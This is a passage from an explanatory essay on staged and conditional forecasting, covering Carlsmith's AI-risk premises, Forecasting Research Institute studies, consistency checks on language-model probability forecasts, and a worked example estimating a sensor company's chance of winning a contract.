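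Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the gap is in the opposite direction. Their median estimates for each premise multiply to 9.8%, but the median of their overall estimates is 2.8%. Different reviewers were sceptical about different premises. One gave 10% to the first, another 0.1% to the third and another 10% to the fourth. A single low estimate is enough to make a reviewer's overall figure small, but it hardly affects the median for that premise. To look for bias in staged estimates, researchers need to compare the product of each person's estimates with their direct estimate.

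Good Judgment did ask the superforecasters for this comparison in its survey. It explained the worry about many stages, then asked whether the product of their stage estimates differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith doesn't tally the answers in his post. He also points out that the last premise is largely a matter of ethics, so the superforecasters' record is weak evidence on whether their 40% is better than his 95%.

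### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied conditional questions in a different form. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

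McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by the value of information, which depends on how far a forecaster expects to revise on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise the forecast to 5.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. The average size of the change is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9 percentage points. Another event would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Its average change is about 0.1 points, so the question about the first event ranks higher.

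Nine of the 13 new questions tested were more informative than all ten of the popular questions from forecasting platforms used for comparison. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while the best popular question scored 0.28%.

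These figures describe revisions that eight people expected to make, and most of their answers were quick judgments about improbable events. If people revise less when they suppose something than when they learn it, the scores are too low, perhaps by different amounts for different questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that once questions begin to resolve in 2030, further research could check whether forecasters change their views as they had expected. This would directly test the guess about imagined successes, with experienced forecasters and real events.

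Conditional questions can also show where two people's models differ. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes asking people many questions about the same final outcome under different conditions, then comparing which conditions matter most to each person. It also suggests that a forecaster borrow somebody else's breakdown of a problem and fill in new probabilities. For a staged forecast, this is an easy way to find out how much the answer depends on the choice of stages.

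### The Institute's tournaments and panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. It announced the first accuracy results three years later (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Carlsmith noted that the experts and superforecasters still disagreed after arguing about the risks. But a participant commented on his post that there had been barely any arguing, at least in their own group. The lasting disagreement is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to one another's reasons.

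In 2025, the Institute started a panel that answers new questions about AI roughly once a month. It had 339 experts at launch and, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

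An early success should change each expert's forecast, and it is also evidence about which experts to trust. Someone who relies on the whole panel therefore has reason to revise more than a typical expert does.

One question asked the experts on the panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert could answer 23% and still be certain that most of the panel would choose something slower. Because the figure is not a probability of rapid progress, forecasters cannot use it as the first stage of a staged forecast.

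The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a later wave that asked when AGI would arrive. Answers to such a question can depend on an unstated condition. For example, an expert might give an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Someone repeating that date could easily leave out the condition, but the expert gives only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

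In another survey, from March 2026, economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and members of the public predicted US economic growth. The median forecast in each group was about 2.5% a year. When the experts assumed rapid AI progress, with machines better than people at many mental and physical tasks, their forecast rose to around 4%. That is a large revision for a growth rate, but nobody can tell yet whether it is large enough. The experts may have pictured today's economy with better software, or they may have thought carefully about what would still slow growth.

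### Why platforms have few answers so far

Forecasting platforms let users answer conditional questions in pairs, one assuming a condition is met and one assuming it isn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has four such pairs based on the Institute's study. The series runs until 2100.

Only one question in each pair can be scored, because the other's condition won't be met. This makes late stages especially hard to study. If two earlier hurdles are independent and each has a 30% chance of being cleared, a platform that asks 1,000 questions about third hurdles can expect to score only about 90. Nobody seems to have published a large enough comparison of conditional forecasts with outcomes to show whether staged forecasts give late stages too low a probability.

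A platform can check conditional forecasts without waiting for the final outcome. When a condition comes true, the platform can compare the last conditional forecast made before the news with the ordinary forecast made just after it. If people had correctly anticipated how the news would change their forecasts, the two should agree on average. Any single case could mislead, because the news usually brings other facts with it. Trump's victories, for example, also revealed his margins. Over hundreds of conditions, the effects of these other facts should roughly cancel, and a consistent jump in one direction would show how far people had under-revised.

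### Whether language models' probabilities fit together

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of conditional questions in a day, and the model can answer each one without seeing its other answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether models' forecasts obeyed the rules of probability. One test used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A) × P(B|A) to equal P(B) × P(A|B), since both are the probability that A and B happen together.

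Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models' forecasts follow the chain rule. They asked eight models for the probability of one event, the probability of a second given the first, and the probability of both. Another test used three events. If a model gives 50% to the first event, 50% to the second given the first, and 40% to both, its answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply 25% for both. If these probabilities were prices, a trader could use the first two to buy a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if both events happen, then sell the same ticket back for 40 cents. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit such a trader could guarantee.

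A set of forecasts failed a test if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the two-event test in 41% of cases based on questions from forecasting platforms and 66% of those based on news articles. It failed the three-event test in 30% and 54% of cases, respectively.

The models that did better on these tests tended to forecast more accurately. For the two-event test, the correlation was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. A test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1 was a much weaker predictor of accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the reason may be that a model can pass that simpler test by answering 50% to everything, but would fail the chain-rule test because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. The people who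 answered "about even" to the Mars and space agency questions would have failed the chain-rule test too.

But a forecaster who treats every pair of events as independent will pass the chain-rule test. If such a forecaster gives each of two hurdles a 50% chance of being cleared, they will also give the second a 50% chance once the first is cleared, and a 25% chance that both are cleared. These estimates are consistent, but the last two may be wrong if the hurdles share causes. The tests can therefore catch a forecaster whose answers conflict, but not one who consistently ignores shared causes.

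Newer models still give conflicting answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns. One model gave a 40% chance to a return in one range, 38% to a return in the next range, and 82% to a return in either, when the total should have been 78%. Such conflicts let a bettor guarantee a profit by betting against the model's probabilities. Including events that linked two stocks or two days raised that profit, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Irrelevant remarks also raised it, including a user's mention that their phone battery was at 70%.

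Asking about all 14 possible events in one query almost removed the inconsistency for the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing more loosely related events made the inconsistency worse. Telling the model to start from past frequencies didn't help. The 14 events all concerned one stock's return on one day, so it is only a guess that the same would hold for conditional questions about the stages of a project.

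### Making the numbers agree

The easy way to make forecasts of the parts agree with the forecast of the whole is to adjust all the numbers by a formula. When Paleka and colleagues tried this with a small model, its answers became more consistent with the rules they had corrected for, but no more consistent with other rules and no more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by using the reasoning behind forecasts to revise them. They took a question, wrote several related ones, and had GPT-5.1 search for news and forecast each separately. A second model, trained for the task, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning together and revised the set. This lowered the average squared error by 9.3% on 1,587 test questions, compared with 2.8% for moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set and 6.6% for averaging ten separate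 forecasts of the same event. When the trained model saw the numbers without the reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%.

The related questions covered opposites, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes and nested events, but no conditional probabilities. A model without the special training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate, so reading the reasons isn't enough by itself. Still, this is the best available evidence for the common advice to check a staged forecast by also judging the whole outcome directly, and to find out why the two answers differ before changing either. Simply averaging them may mix a good forecast with a bad one.

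Changing the order of the stages also helps, since the chance that all of them succeed doesn't depend on the order. Suppose somebody gives A a 60% chance and B, assuming A, 50%, which makes 30% for both, but gives B alone only 20%. A and B together can't be more likely than B alone, so at least one of these estimates has to change. Reversing the order often makes the questions easier to answer. It is hard to guess whether a product that has passed its safety tests will find a large customer, but if it has found one, it almost certainly passed its tests. Reordering is a sound check on the arithmetic, though nobody seems to have tested whether people who use it forecast better.

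Forecasters can also check an estimate by listing the stages for the opposite outcome. Soares thought survival should be the outcome with many requirements, and Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, also objected to a list built around how catastrophe happens. A forecaster who gives each of six steps to disaster a 50% chance gets a 1.6% chance of disaster. The same forecaster might also list six things that have to go right and give each an 80% chance, which makes a 26% chance of success and a 74% chance of disaster. These estimates contradict each other, and neither is trustworthy until the forecaster has found out why they differ.

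Lifland's answers also show how much other routes can add. His six figures gave a 30% chance of catastrophe by Carlsmith's path, but he put the chance of any catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%. To avoid counting the same world twice, a forecaster should estimate the chance of each other route in the worlds where the main path has failed.

### Picturing the world in which the condition is true

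Before judging the next hurdle, a forecaster can also imagine how the earlier ones were cleared and write a short history, with dates and reasons. This makes it harder to forget the money, tools and time that success brings or uses up. The forecaster also has to decide whether the earlier successes came from luck or method, because the two can imply very different odds for the next hurdle.

A vivid history can seem more likely than it is, as when adding an invasion of Poland to a scenario made a diplomatic break seem more probable. It is safer to write two or three histories that end with the same success, including one that depends on luck, and weight the forecast from each by how likely that history is. Nobody appears to have tested this method on staged forecasts.

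Prospective hindsight asks people to explain a future event as though it had already happened. In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for an event when told that it was certain. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. This suggests that a forecaster should write "the trial succeeded" instead of "the trial might succeed", but needn't imagine looking back from a later date. However, the researchers studied explanations, and giving more reasons doesn't necessarily make a probability estimate more accurate.

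A forecaster can also write a headline announcing that the prerequisite has been met, then answer as if it had appeared that morning. The experiments with cards and balls suggest this might help, but a person reading an invented headline is still only supposing that the news is true, and even people who actually saw the ball revised their estimates too little.

Naming the shared cause avoids much of this effort. The forecaster names the unknown fact that would explain a success, gives each possibility a probability and judges the hurdles separately within each, rather than trying to feel surprised by the success. The chain rule then gives the revised forecasts. Geologists work this way when they separate the chance of a source rock from the chance of everything else. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends a similar approach for the company's own software. Its example is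 forecasting when the United States will lift a restriction on an AI model, which depends on whether the restriction was a mistake or a response to a real security risk. The software also forecasts outcomes with and without the condition together, and has a separate tool for conditions that the user controls.

This is a company's documentation and doesn't report a test. It also advises users that if the two forecasts are nearly the same, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. That may be the reason, but the students who supposed that Clinton had won a state also gave nearly the same answer as those who supposed nothing, even though the condition did matter. A forecaster who gets two equal numbers should try to think of a reason they would differ before accepting the result.

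### A three-hurdle project

Suppose a small company has designed a sensor that measures pollution in water, and an engineer there wants to estimate its chance of winning a contract with a large water company within three years. Before doing any arithmetic, she estimates the chance directly at 30%. She also lists three hurdles: a field trial, an official certificate and the contract. Judging each by what she knows today, she gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. Multiplying these gives 6%.

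She looks for an unknown fact that would affect all three hurdles and picks whether the sensor stays accurate after months in dirty water. She gives this a 50% chance, then judges each hurdle in both cases.

| Hurdle | Sensor stays accurate | Sensor drifts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Certificate | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Contract | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The averages match her first figures, so she hasn't become more optimistic about any single hurdle. But the chance of clearing all three is now 14%, the average of 28% if the sensor stays accurate and 0.2% if it drifts.

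Next she writes a history of the first two successes. As she writes, she remembers that many water companies prefer certified equipment, so the certificate would help with the contract. She raises the chance of a contract from 50% to 60% for an accurate sensor and from 10% to 20% for one that drifts. The total rises to 17%. When she adds dates to the history, she finds that the trial and the certificate would take 26 months, leaving ten months to negotiate a contract. She cuts her two estimates for the contract to 45% and 10%, and the total falls to 13%.

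She then considers whether a water company might buy the sensor uncertified to monitor rivers, where the rules are looser. If the trial succeeds but the certificate doesn't come, she gives such a sale a 20% chance if the sensor is accurate and 5% if it drifts. This adds nearly 3 percentage points, for a final forecast of 16%.

| Forecast | Chance of a contract |
|---|---|
| Three stand-alone figures multiplied | 6% |
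| With the shared cause | 14% |
| With the help from the certificate | 17% |
| With the time used up | 13% |
| With sales that need no certificate | 16% |

Under her final figures, the chance of a contract is 30% if the sensor stays accurate and about 1% if it drifts. Her direct estimate of 30% was therefore reasonable for a sensor that works, which is probably what she had been picturing. She should keep the 16% unless she has evidence that the sensor is more likely than not to stay accurate.

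These numbers are all invented, and different ones could have lowered the forecast. If the hurdles had no shared cause, the certificate didn't help with sales, and time ran short, her answer would have been below 6% before she counted other routes.

Before the trial starts, she should also write down how likely she expects a contract to seem if the trial succeeds. Her figures imply 31%. If it succeeds and she then says 50%, she should check whether she learned anything from the trial besides its success. If she didn't, either her earlier estimate was too low or she is overreacting to the good news.
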